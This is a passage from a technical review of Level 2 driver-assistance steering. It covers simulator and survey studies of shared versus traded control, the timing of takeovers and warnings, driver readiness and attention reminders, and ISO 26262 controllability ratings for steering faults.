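George, Abbink and colleagues at Delft University of Technology provide a direct comparison for the kind of error that a Level 2 driver has to catch. Their 24 participants sat in a fixed simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that produced realistic torques. The car travelled on a two-lane country road at 50 km/h, a speed drivers could not change. In each drive of about 103 s, they overtook nine slower vehicles while avoiding five oncoming ones.

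Each person drove once manually, then four times with each kind of control in random order. In every automated drive, the automation followed a recorded path that led to a collision with an undetected motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. In traded mode, authority switched at the 0.2 Nm threshold described earlier. In shared mode, driver and automation could both apply torque throughout.

The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, which allows comparison between measures with different units.

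| Measure | Shared compared with traded control | Size of difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction time | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Peak driver torque | Lower | 0.57 |
| Smallest time to collision | Larger | 0.35 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | 1.37 |
| Average torque conflict | No significant difference | 0.10 |
| Steering reversals, jerk, deviation from the recorded path | No significant difference | 0.10 or less |

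Peak torque was lower in shared mode even though the motor never disengaged. Drivers probably needed less force because they corrected the path sooner, before they had to swerve sharply. The lack of a difference in torque conflict is harder to interpret because George and colleagues averaged conflict over the whole drive, so brief conflict beside the motorcyclist would have had little effect on the average.

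Reaction times in the two modes are not strictly comparable. Timing started when the motor's torque began to change sharply, and ended at the onset of torque conflict in shared mode but at the transfer of authority in traded mode. A driver in shared mode who holds the wheel steady creates a conflict as soon as the motor pulls, even without deciding to take over. A firm grip could also trigger the switch in traded mode, but one participant described being disengaged from the wheel in that mode, and drivers who have let go need time to grip it again. The numbers of takeovers are also hard to compare, because each new conflict in shared mode counted as a takeover. Time to collision doesn't depend on these definitions, so it is the more trustworthy sign of a safety benefit. It also favoured shared control, though by a much smaller margin.

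After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10. They tended to rate control, safety and trust higher with shared control, although the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. Participants felt similarly responsible in both modes.

Slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One explanation is that drivers who feel in control become complacent and may wait longer. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control produced both higher control ratings and faster reactions. But their regression had already adjusted for the difference between modes, so that comparison doesn't rule out complacency within each mode. They also suggest that late corrections have to be larger, which gives drivers a stronger feeling of having changed what the car did. The link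 could also be due to chance, as it was one of only two significant links among the 15 they tested. If it is real, engineers who tune steering for a feeling of control could end up favouring later responses.

The other significant link was between greater torque conflict and drivers feeling less understood by the car. The automation followed a fixed path and didn't adapt to drivers, so low torque conflict can give them the false impression that the car is responding to their intentions.

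The participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. They had been told to expect dangerous errors and met one in every automated drive, so the experiment cannot show whether shared control keeps people attentive through weeks without a failure. Both modes were also deliberately basic, and a traded system that sounded a chime when it handed over control might have done better. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their way of measuring control, which is fair given a sample of 24 drivers.

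### What owners say they would do

Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed 1,260 American owners who regularly use such systems. The survey ran online between August 2023 and March 2024. Each owner watched videos filmed from a car of their own brand with the automation switched on. In one, the road was empty. In another, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was running along the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed.

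The four systems are useful to compare because each way of responding to the driver's steering appears in one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that after a driver steered to one side of the lane, Tesla's system stayed off until the driver restarted it. GM's could resume by itself, but only after the driver had brought the car back to the centre and stopped steering.

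| | Tesla Autopilot | GM Super Cruise | Ford BlueCruise | Nissan ProPILOT Assist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane centering while the driver steers | Stops | Stops | Stays on | Stays on |
| Hands-free driving | No | On some roads | On some roads | No |
| Would have no hands on the wheel: empty road | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| No hands: trailer on the line | 8% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| No hands: swerving trailer | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |
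| Would steer to one side: swerving trailer | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |

Mueller and colleagues adjusted for how often people normally drove hands-free and found that owners of cooperative systems were less likely than owners whose systems switched off to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. They were 40% less likely beside the steady trailer and 48% less likely beside the swerving one, but the groups did not differ significantly on the empty road. In absolute terms, roughly 10% of owners whose systems switched off would have had no hands on the wheel in the swerving scenario, compared with 5% of owners whose systems stayed on. Most people in every group said they would use both hands.

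Owners of cooperative systems were also 26% to 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, depending on the scenario. These figures adjust for what they said they would do without the automation.

Most owners in all four groups thought that their lane centering stayed on while they steered, which was wrong for Tesla and GM owners. Their mistake weakens the argument that switching off prevents mode confusion, because a driver with this belief may nudge the car aside, relax and expect the motor to keep steering. The survey didn't establish how often this happens on the road, where a chime or a changed display may correct the mistake.

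The finding also complicates the explanation for the main result. Mueller suggests that drivers may be reluctant to steer if they have to keep reactivating the system. But drivers who had often reactivated it would presumably know that it switches off. The design may still shape habits that owners don't think about, as she also proposes. Or people who like to steer may prefer certain brands. The cars also differ in ways besides cooperation, including their displays, attention reminders and the feel of the wheel. With just two brands in each group, adjusting for owners' habits can't remove all of these influences. Hands-free capability is an unlikely explanation, because the gap appears both between the two hands-free systems and between the two hands-on systems.

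These answers describe only what owners intend to do. Owners watching a video have time to think and know that gripping the wheel is the responsible answer, but they may act differently when tired or distracted on a real motorway. The survey is evidence that cooperative steering is associated with greater willingness to take part, but Mueller and colleagues did not measure whether these owners would correct an error sooner.

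The survey's classifications apply to the versions on sale at the time, and carmakers can change steering behaviour with a software update. The survey also left out Tesla's Full Self-Driving and Nissan's hands-free ProPILOT Assist 2.0, so its classifications may not apply to everything these brands sell in late 2026.

### Guidance after a takeover request

A car can also trade control with the driver during the drive and share it briefly at the handover. *Highly Automated Driving*, van Dintel's 2019 master's thesis at Delft, tested this with 30 drivers in a moving simulator. The drivers played a tablet game while the car drove itself at 100 km/h, until a stationary vehicle appeared ahead and the car requested a takeover 5 or 7 s before reaching it. The driver then either steered alone (traded control) or steered while the motor kept guiding the car and helped with the lane change (shared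 control).

Guidance made the paths more consistent and reduced peak lateral acceleration. Drivers also steered off a collision course earlier. However, they passed closer to the obstacle, and torque conflict was greater when they had only 5 s.

Timing explains much of the conflict. The software planned every lane change to last 4 s. With a 5 s time budget, drivers with guidance responded after 1.98 s on average and had about 3 s left, so the planned manoeuvre was unfinished when they reached the obstacle. They wanted to turn more sharply than the planned path and had to push against the motor. With a 7 s budget they had about 4.3 s left, enough to complete the planned path. Even then, drivers without guidance left more clearance, so timing doesn't explain the whole difference. Guidance that steadies a hurried driver can therefore limit a sharp evasive manoeuvre, unless the software detects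 the urgency and plans a sharper path.

Four drivers failed to avoid the obstacle with traded control and one with shared control. All five had failed to respond in time. The two designs behaved identically until a driver responded, so shared control's guidance does not explain the difference.

*Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents steering guidance that adapts to the driver's recovery. While the driver's control is still poor, the motor actively guides the wheel. Once the driver's attention and steering have recovered, the motor makes only slight corrections until the handover is complete. The comparison system faded out the automation's torque at 2.5 Nm per second.

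Lv and colleagues tested the two-phase system and the fade with 26 people in a real car at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Steering became stable after 4.4 s on average with the two-phase system. With the fade, this took 8.0 s when drivers kept to their lane and 7.9 s when they changed lanes. These times are measured to the point of steady steering rather than the first input. Some of the improvement may come from the motor, which was still smoothing the steering during the measurement. The tests included no emergencies, and the researchers had told participants to expect torque from the wheel.

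Strong guidance suits takeovers that the car requests better than those that drivers start themselves. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020) compared the two in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*. Their 16 simulator drivers experienced different levels of guidance for 2, 7 or 15 s before they had to change lanes. When the car had requested the takeover, drivers tended to let strong guidance do the steering. When they had started it themselves, they pushed against the guidance, and their steering effort was almost 50% higher.

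After a takeover request, some drivers seemed to think the car was still in charge, and half of them then wandered more in the lane when strong guidance ended abruptly. Drivers who had chosen to take over were already more engaged, and the guidance mostly hindered them. A driver who corrects a silent failure also starts the takeover, which suggests that the motor should give way quickly. This evidence is indirect, though, because Maggi and colleagues told drivers in advance when to take over and the automation was working properly.

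### Stiffness that adapts to the risk

Instead of fixing the stiffness, Zwaan kept the wheel light while the car was safe and stiffened it as the time to lane crossing fell. Below 2 s, the stiffness in newton metres per degree followed a smooth curve:

stiffness = 0.0085 + 0.017 × [1 + cos(π(t + 2) ÷ 4)]

Here t is the time to lane crossing in seconds, and the angle in the cosine is in radians. The stiffness is 0.0085 at 2 s or more, about 0.0135 at 1 s and 0.0255 at the line. It rises no further beyond the line, because the driver may have a reason to leave the lane that the software can't recognise. One version stiffened the wheel in both directions. Another stiffened it only towards the nearby line, so that steering back to safety stayed easy.

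Fourteen drivers tried both versions, along with constant low and high stiffness, on a simulated road whose lanes alternated between 3.6 m and 2.2 m wide. On most sections, adaptive stiffness produced smaller torque conflicts than constant high stiffness. Safety margins were generally similar for all the guidance settings, including the lightest, so the experiment did not show that extra stiffness makes driving safer. There was also no clear advantage in stiffening the wheel in only one direction.

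Adapting to risk can work against the driver in a silent failure. If the software has mistaken a repair seam for a lane line, it calculates the time to lane crossing from the wrong line. It may then treat a driver steering back into the real lane as leaving the lane, and stiffen the wheel against the correction. Mueller and colleagues describe a different strategy, used by some carmakers, in which the motor resists firmly when the driver first turns the wheel, then quickly gives way as the driver keeps turning. This lets a persistent driver override the motor even when the software has the lane in the wrong place.

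## How warning, steering resistance and readiness combine

A clear warning helps a driver notice a steering error sooner, and low resistance at the wheel makes the correction quicker and stronger. Both help the driver correct the error in the limited time available, so one can partly make up for the other. How much time either saves depends on the driver's readiness, meaning whether the driver is watching the road, holding the wheel and paying attention when the error begins.

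### The latest moment to respond

Take the car from the earlier examples, travelling at 110 km/h with 0.8 m between its side and the lane line. This time it doesn't drift at a steady speed. The automation suddenly steers left and gives the car a constant sideways acceleration a. After t seconds the car has moved ½at² and is moving sideways at a speed of at. The driver's correction then slows this movement at a rate b, and the car travels another (at)² ÷ 2b before it stops approaching the line. It stays in its lane if these distances add up to no more than the margin m:

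½at² + (at)² ÷ 2b ≤ m

Solving for t gives the latest safe response time:

t = √(2m ÷ (a(1 + a/b)))

With m = 0.8 m and a = 1 m/s², the driver has about 1.10 s to respond if b is 3 m/s² and 0.98 s if b is 1.5 m/s². If the driver does nothing, the car reaches the line after 1.26 s. The table shows the latest safe response time for gentler and sharper errors.

| Sideways acceleration caused by the error | Strong correction (b = 3 m/s²) | Moderate correction (b = 1.5 m/s²) | Weak correction (b = 0.5 m/s²) |
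| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.66 s | 1.55 s | 1.26 s |
| 1 m/s² | 1.10 s | 0.98 s | 0.73 s |
| 2 m/s² | 0.69 s | 0.59 s | 0.40 s |

The sharpness of the error matters more than the strength of the correction. Halving the error's acceleration, a, from 1 to 0.5 m/s² gives a driver with a strong correction 0.56 s more, while doubling the correction's acceleration, b, from 1.5 to 3 m/s² gives only 0.12 s more. Limiting how sharply the automation can steer is therefore effective protection, but the usual limits are not strict enough to make errors easy to catch. *Safety*, a documentation page for comma.ai's driver-assistance software openpilot, describes limits under which full steering takes 0.9 s to move the car 1 m sideways, equivalent to a constant acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². In the example, that acceleration would leave the driver about 0.6 s, even with a strong correction.

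The formula simplifies considerably by assuming a straight road, no initial sideways speed, and an error of constant strength. Speed doesn't appear because a already includes its effect. At a given steering angle, sideways acceleration rises roughly with the square of speed. The correction b is a net figure, so if the motor is still steering towards the line, the driver has to cancel a before producing any b.

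The least realistic assumption is that the correction takes full effect at once. If the car's acceleration changes evenly over 0.4 s from its value during the error to its value under full correction, a driver with the strong correction has to start within about 0.9 s, not 1.10 s. The formula also covers the motion only until the car stops approaching the line, so it ignores any overshoot on the way back.

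### Trading a clearer warning against an easier wheel

Suppose a stiffer wheel halves the correction from 3 to 1.5 m/s². A warning that makes the driver respond 0.12 s sooner would cancel the loss. However, resistance can also delay the correction. In the earlier example, where the driver's torque builds up at 10 Nm per second, the driver took 0.25 s longer to reach a 3.5 Nm threshold than a 1 Nm one. If the stiffer wheel has both effects, the warning has to make the driver respond about 0.37 s sooner.

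An earlier response and lower steering resistance can substitute for each other only within limits. If the driver can't overcome the motor, the car leaves its lane however early the warning makes the driver respond. If the driver first responds after 1.3 s, the car has already crossed the line, so even the lowest steering resistance would not have kept it in the lane.

The benefit also depends on how much drivers differ. Suppose, as an invented case, that response times average 0.9 s with a standard deviation of 0.3 s and follow a log-normal distribution, and that a warning makes every driver 0.2 s faster. These are the shares of drivers who would leave the lane when a is 1 m/s²:

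| | No warning | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate correction (b = 1.5 m/s²) | 34% | 16% |
| Strong correction (b = 3 m/s²) | 22% | 10% |

The time savings add up to 0.32 s, but the numbers of drivers kept in their lane can't be added in the same way. The stronger correction keeps 12 more drivers in 100 in their lane without the warning but only 6 more with it, because the warning already helps some of the same drivers. With a much sharper error, the two improvements together can help more drivers than the sum of their separate effects, because nearly everyone is too late with either one alone and some drivers come within the limit only with both.

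*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) did this kind of calculation with measured response times. Drivers supervised a simulated car in a bend while the automation developed steering errors that ranged from negligible to urgent. In some trials, they also counted spoken letters. Both the severity of the error and the counting task affected how quickly drivers responded and how much their response times varied. The resulting model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel, so the predictions exclude any delay from steering resistance.

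Measured steering responses suggest that a limit near 1.1 s is hard to meet. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) expect a surprised driver who is steering manually to respond in 0.6 to 1.2 s. In their simulator experiment, the automation reached its limit in a bend and the car headed for the oncoming lane. The 32 drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 s to steer, and none controlled the situation safely. Paula and colleagues also cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which a crosswind pushed the car out of its lane on a straight road. Drivers supervising the automation took 1.27 s on average to steer, compared with 0.69 s for those driving manually. At these average times, the strong correction in the example above would keep the manual driver in the lane but not the supervising driver.

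A warning helps only if it comes before the driver would have noticed the problem anyway. Paula's group tested cars with Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot in tight bends and found that the urgent message to take over the steering appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line. A louder message would not give the driver more time before the crossing. An easier override has an advantage over a clearer warning in silent failures because it works even when the software has not detected its error.

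### What happens when researchers change the warning or the resistance

Three experiments at the German Aerospace Center on automatic collision-avoidance steering come closest to testing both factors. In *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, Hesse, Schieben and colleagues also triggered the steering when there was no obstacle, so drivers had to stop it from taking the car into the next lane. They counted a driver as having recovered if the car moved less than 0.85 m sideways.

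In the first experiment, drivers travelled at 100 km/h in a simulator and the motor applied up to 9.9 Nm of torque. Beforehand, some drivers felt two short pulls on the wheel in the direction the car was about to steer, and others heard a beep. In the third experiment, also at 100 km/h, the car disconnected the steering wheel during the manoeuvre, and drivers regained control only by turning it more than 22° the other way.

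| Warning before the false manoeuvre | Recovered, wheel connected (9.9 Nm) | Recovered, wheel disconnected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 of 10 | 0 of 14 |
| Pull on the wheel in the direction of steering | 6 of 10 | 0 of 14 |
| Beep | 1 of 10 | not tested |
| Vibration without direction | not tested | 0 of 14 |

With the wheel connected, drivers recovered significantly more often after the pulls than after the beep, but neither warning differed significantly from no warning. Every driver had already experienced a justified manoeuvre, so those who heard the same beep again may have wrongly expected another obstacle and let the car steer. With the wheel disconnected, all the drivers eventually steered far enough to regain control, but this took about 0.7 s on average, and the car had left its lane by then. Hesse and colleagues calculate that even a reaction after 0.5 s would have been too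 late.

The pattern fits the idea that a warning is useful only when the driver can act on it in time. But the two experiments also differed in the design and timing of their warnings. The warning came 0.7 s before the steering in the first experiment's collision test and about 0.4 s before it in the third's. The comparison can't separate these differences from the effect of the wheel.

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) varied the resistance itself in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, an experiment that de Winter used in the debate over shared control. They assigned 48 drivers to gentle, stiff or disconnected steering in a simulator at 60 km/h. The stiff motor resisted with about 0.32 Nm per degree and the gentle one with 0.10 Nm per degree. Each driver met eight obstacles that the automation steered around correctly, followed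 by one automation failure. The table gives the number of collisions.

| | Gentle | Stiff | Disconnected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation steers correctly | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Automation ignores an obstacle | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Automation steers into oncoming traffic for no reason | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Drivers with stiff steering said that they had recognised the false manoeuvre but found it difficult to override in time. They needed an earlier warning or less resistance, rather than a clearer warning. The difference between gentle and stiff steering was significant for the false manoeuvre but not for the ignored obstacle. But drivers with gentle steering interfered with many correct manoeuvres. This drawback is specific to emergency steering, where the automation acts because the driver may be about to crash.

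Witt, Raisch and colleagues, in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, instead varied the warning and kept the steering wheel easy to override. Twenty people drove a modified BMW on a motorway in Phoenix, Arizona. A safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, once with an urgent warning and once without. Among the 18 drivers with usable video, the time from the start of the drift to the first steering input ranged from 0.42 to 1.44 s, and drivers were significantly faster with the warning. They began steering almost as soon as they touched the steering wheel. Nobody lost control, although in several cases one of the car's wheels crossed the line.

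The warned drift always came first. Practice would have made drivers faster in the second, unwarned drift, so the order probably didn't create the warning's advantage, unless drivers had relaxed by then. The more serious limit is that the safety driver triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive. A warning should save much more time for someone looking at a phone.

No published experiment appears to have varied warning clarity and override torque in combination. Park and colleagues varied the strength of lane-keeping torque in combination with how early it began to act, but did not vary a warning. *Automated Driving Systems* (2022) describes a simulator that combined a spring-like guiding torque with a takeover request, but used the same visual signal and tone for every sudden event. The joint effect of warning clarity and override torque is therefore inferred from the mechanics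 and from experiments that changed only one of them.

That inference could be wrong if the warning and the steering resistance interact through the driver's behaviour. If an alarm startles a driver into jerking the wheel, the car would swerve more with a light wheel than with a stiffer one. The loudest warning and the lightest wheel may therefore not be the best combination.

A combination that improves safety on average could also work badly for some drivers. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested steering assistance during takeovers with 32 simulator drivers. The assistance improved safety overall, but it widened the differences between drivers when another vehicle suddenly braked. The researchers attribute this mainly to drivers who found the assistance mentally demanding.

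### Hands on the wheel or eyes alone

A driver whose hands are already on the wheel saves the time it takes to reach it. Gold, Damböck and colleagues measured this in a BMW simulator at 120 km/h for their paper *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*. The automation prompted drivers to stop a visual task and monitor the road. Some were told only to watch the road, and others also to put their hands on the wheel. Two seconds later, a pedestrian stepped into the lane or a trailer-mounted compressor rolled into it.

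Drivers with their hands on the wheel intervened 1.94 s after the danger appeared, and those who only watched took 2.24 s. A separate group driving manually took 1.70 s. The 0.3 s gap between the two monitoring groups was not statistically significant, but it matches the time needed to move the hands, and Paula and colleagues cite the same figure from another experiment. In the 110 km/h example, intervening 0.3 s sooner helps more than doubling the corrective acceleration.

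The watching group also failed to intervene in 10 of 33 situations, compared with 2 of 20 for the group with hands on the wheel (p = 0.087). This could matter more than the delay, but the groups weren't fully random, because some drivers ignored their instructions and Gold and colleagues grouped drivers by what they actually did. People who chose to hold the wheel may have been more cautious. The hands-on group also looked back at the road sooner, perhaps because the instruction to take the wheel sounded more urgent.

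Other experiments found no benefit from having hands on the wheel. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues report that requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not change how they responded to an object in their path. Drivers with high trust in the automation tended to respond late and crash, while those with low trust responded appropriately. In a related study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and Tivesten found that 21 of 76 drivers crashed into a car or a bag while looking straight at it, despite attention reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits. These drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act.

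These results concern a car that fails to avoid something, where the wheel doesn't move and the driver's hands get no information from it. In a steering error, the motor pulls on the wheel, so the driver can feel it. In *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving*, Garbacik, Mastory and colleagues (2021) gave 61 drivers unexpected steering torques in a Jeep on a closed track, at speeds up to 110 km/h. Hand position, the size of the torque and how quickly it rose all significantly affected how well drivers recovered. With at least one hand on the wheel, they could control errors as high as 1.7 Nm, rising at 5 Nm per second.

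This is the most direct evidence that readiness and steering torque have to be considered together. However, the torque in the test was the error itself, not the force required to switch the automation off. The 1.7 Nm figure is also specific to the test vehicle, because another car may turn more sharply for the same torque.

### Keeping drivers looking and in practice

Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving*, combined two ways of keeping drivers ready for a Level 3 takeover. The 88 drivers analysed travelled at 130 km/h in a moving BMW simulator while doing a task that required constant attention. To vary where drivers looked, the task appeared either in a head-up display in front of the road or on a tablet near the gear lever. Some drivers also practised with four non-critical takeovers, each followed by at least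 30 s of manual driving, while for others the automation drove without a break. After about 13 minutes, everyone got an urgent takeover request 4.8 s before reaching two crashed vehicles behind a bend.

Drivers who had both the head-up display and the practice took 0.55 s less to switch off the automation than drivers who had neither, a reduction of 29%. At 130 km/h, the car travels nearly 20 m in that time. The standard deviation of their steering wheel angle was also 37% lower. Both figures are differences between medians.

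The location of the task affected how soon drivers put their hands on the wheel, but practice did not. Task location and practice both affected how soon drivers switched off the automation by steering, braking or pressing a button. Practice therefore seems to have helped mainly after drivers reached the wheel, perhaps because they had recently felt how the car responded.

Dillmann and colleagues describe the effects as additive because they found no significant interaction between task location and practice. That is reasonable, but with only 88 drivers in four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate interaction. Only the group with both advantages differed significantly from the group with neither. Eight drivers crashed, spread roughly evenly across the groups, so the experiment showed faster and steadier steering but not fewer crashes. The researchers excluded 52 of the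 140 people they recruited, mostly because of simulator errors.

Drivers with the tablet task were somewhat more satisfied when they had practice takeovers than when they did not, while drivers with the head-up display were somewhat less satisfied. The ratings therefore did not show the general dislike of practice takeovers that earlier researchers had feared.

In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, Ansar and Farooq (2024) also found that experience helps. Across 304 takeovers by 104 people, those who had taken over before or were familiar with automated vehicles were less likely to respond slowly. Drivers took longer to respond to takeover requests when they were doing other tasks. They took over by using a trigger behind the wheel, so this experience gave them no practice in overpowering a steering motor.

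### Displays of the mode and of what the car sees

Mode displays and perception displays, which show the lane lines and vehicles the sensors have detected, are of little use in a 1.1 s emergency because a glance at the dashboard could take up most of that time. Like the confidence displays described earlier, they are more useful in the minutes before.

Perception displays could help drivers anticipate some errors and take over sooner. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 drivers to recognise situations that the automation could not handle. They changed where they looked before these failures, and put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than in failures they could not foresee. A display might have the same effect as this training if it showed, for instance, that the car had lost one of the lane lines. It would give no such clue if the software had misclassified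 a repair seam as the line.

*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, reports an on-road study of what eight Dutch driving assessors said while using what seemed to be a Level 3 system in traffic jams. A hidden human was driving. A tablet showed blue when the system was active, orange for a mild takeover request and red for an urgent one. The assessors still wanted the system to be more transparent and predictable. They also kept watching the traffic, although Level 3 doesn't require it, and took over 43 times without a request. The study shows what careful experts want to know, but not whether a better display would make ordinary drivers correct errors sooner.

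Drivers may not know what a mode requires of them even when the display shows the mode correctly. After the BMW drives in Phoenix, some participants wrongly thought that the system was responsible for the driving or would always warn them early. People with no experience of such systems misunderstood who was responsible more often than regular users did. All of them still caught both drifts, so a wrong belief didn't slow them enough to matter while they were watching the road. Such a belief may matter more on a long journey, when it gives them a reason to stop watching.

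Drivers also need to know which control overrides the automation. In another part of Paula and colleagues' experiment, the car braked hard for no reason, and drivers had to press the accelerator to override it. Twenty-five of the 32 drivers failed to do so, even though half of the group had received the information in real owner's manuals. A low override force doesn't help a driver who doesn't think of using that control. Steering away from an error is a more natural response than accelerating out of unwanted braking, so this kind of failure is probably rarer when the steering wheel is the override.

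### Attention reminders and what drivers learn from them

Attention reminders come more slowly than steering errors develop. In the car that Witt and colleagues used, drivers could look away for 3 to 5 s before the first reminder. An urgent takeover request followed after another 4 s, and the car began to stop itself 4 s after that. A steering error like the one in the example would take the car over the line before the first reminder. Monitoring can therefore make drivers more likely to be watching when an error begins, but if a driver has just looked away, the reminder will come too late to help.

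There is no agreed figure for how ready a driver should be. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a technical specification for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars, sets no numerical thresholds. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that any necessary intervention must allow for human response times, which can reach tens of seconds when the driver has to think about the situation. A reminder cannot give the driver that much time after a sharp steering error.

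Readiness also changes as people get used to a car. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes a study of ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a hands-on Level 2 system, for a month. According to figures the institute later corrected, by the end they were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while driving, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

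A larger study of the same model, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), had more mixed results. Its 29 volunteers drove in three groups as Volvo updated the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In the first two groups, this distraction increased in the second half of the month. In the third, which had updated attention reminders, it stayed level but took up more than 30% of the time. IIHS could not tell whether the updates caused the difference, partly because it had recruited more frequent highway drivers for the third group.

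The second study in that report followed 14 drivers new to Tesla's Autopilot for a month as they used a 2020 Model 3. The car checked for hands using only a torque sensor, and drivers could dismiss a reminder by nudging the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or turning a dial. Over just over 12,000 miles (19,000 km), they triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every 5 km. In roughly half the cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect.

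Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Video showed that, around the reminders, drivers increasingly looked away, did other things and had both hands off the wheel. They also let go again sooner once a reminder had stopped. They had learned how long they could wait and what input the sensor required, so the fall in escalated warnings was not a sign that they were becoming more attentive.

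This learning could make both a clear warning and an easy override less effective. A driver who has dismissed hundreds of reminders with a nudge may respond to a real steering alert with the same quick nudge, without looking up. The hand would reach the wheel in time, but the nudge could be too weak to override the motor, and if it did switch the automation off, the driver might not notice. IIHS did not test responses to steering errors, so this risk is only inferred from the habit. The sample was also small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 Autopilot lockouts. Cars that track the driver's eyes with a camera would not accept a nudge as proof of attention, though a month with one might teach drivers other habits.

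## Testing whether drivers can correct a steering error

Before a car goes on sale, its maker has to judge whether ordinary drivers could cope with a steering error. Engineers use the term controllability for the probability that the people involved can avoid harm once a hazardous event has begun. This judgment affects the steering settings and helps determine how reliable the car's electronics have to be.

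### How controllability sets the safety effort

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability ratings are based on an average driver in a suitable condition with standard training, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018).

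| Class | Description | Drivers who can usually avoid harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage; the fault is only a distraction |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% |

Sources disagree about what share of drivers must be able to avoid harm for a fault to be rated C2. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the standard's annex as saying 90% or more, while fka's *Safety requirements for Steer-by-Wire-Steering Systems* (2022), a German test report, gives more than 85%. The 90% figure is better supported because it is quoted directly from the standard. The 85% figure may come from driver testing, since it is about what a test with 20 drivers can show.

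The three ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. If none of the ratings is 0, engineers can find the level by adding them. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. A fault that could kill (S3) in a common situation (E4) is therefore ASIL D if drivers can hardly control it, but only ASIL B if 99% of them can.

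A higher level requires more work on hardware and software. At ASIL D, the standard's target for random hardware failures that defeat a safety goal is fewer than one in 100 million hours, ten times stricter than at ASIL C. Software developers must test the program's decision logic more thoroughly, and the people who check their work must be more independent. If engineers overestimate how well drivers can correct a steering error, they may set the level too low, and the car may have less reliable electronics and produce faults that drivers cannot correct.

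*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, 2018) applied this method for NHTSA, the American road-safety agency. Four of the five hazards it assessed, including too little steering and an unexpected shutdown, were ASIL B if a Level 2 driver was engaged in driving and ASIL D if not. A carmaker that cannot keep drivers engaged therefore needs much more dependable electronics for the same function.

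The fifth hazard, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, was rated ASIL D even with an engaged driver. The analysis assumed no limit on the motor's torque for this hazard, so a limit could justify a lower rating. NHTSA gives 3 Nm as an example of a limit that might let drivers override the system by hand, though such a limit could also restrict how sharp a bend the system can handle.

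*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that the rating will generally rise to C3 for Level 3 and above, because the driver may be unable to exert any control. According to *Controllability and Driving Automation*, when no human can intervene, engineers must either treat the event as uncontrollable and meet the strict requirements that follow, or depart from the standard by rating the risk another way.

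When a car follows a repair seam because its camera mistook it for a lane line, its electronics have not malfunctioned. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of error as a matter of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough. The driver has to make the same correction as in an electronic malfunction, so engineers can use the same kind of test.

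### A fault-injection test from start to finish

In a fault-injection test, researchers trigger a fault and record what the driver does. The engineering company fka ran a series of these tests in 2022 for a German standards working group, with funding from carmakers and steering suppliers. The cars had steer-by-wire, in which electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels. The procedure carries over directly to Level 2, but the results do not, because people were driving manually.

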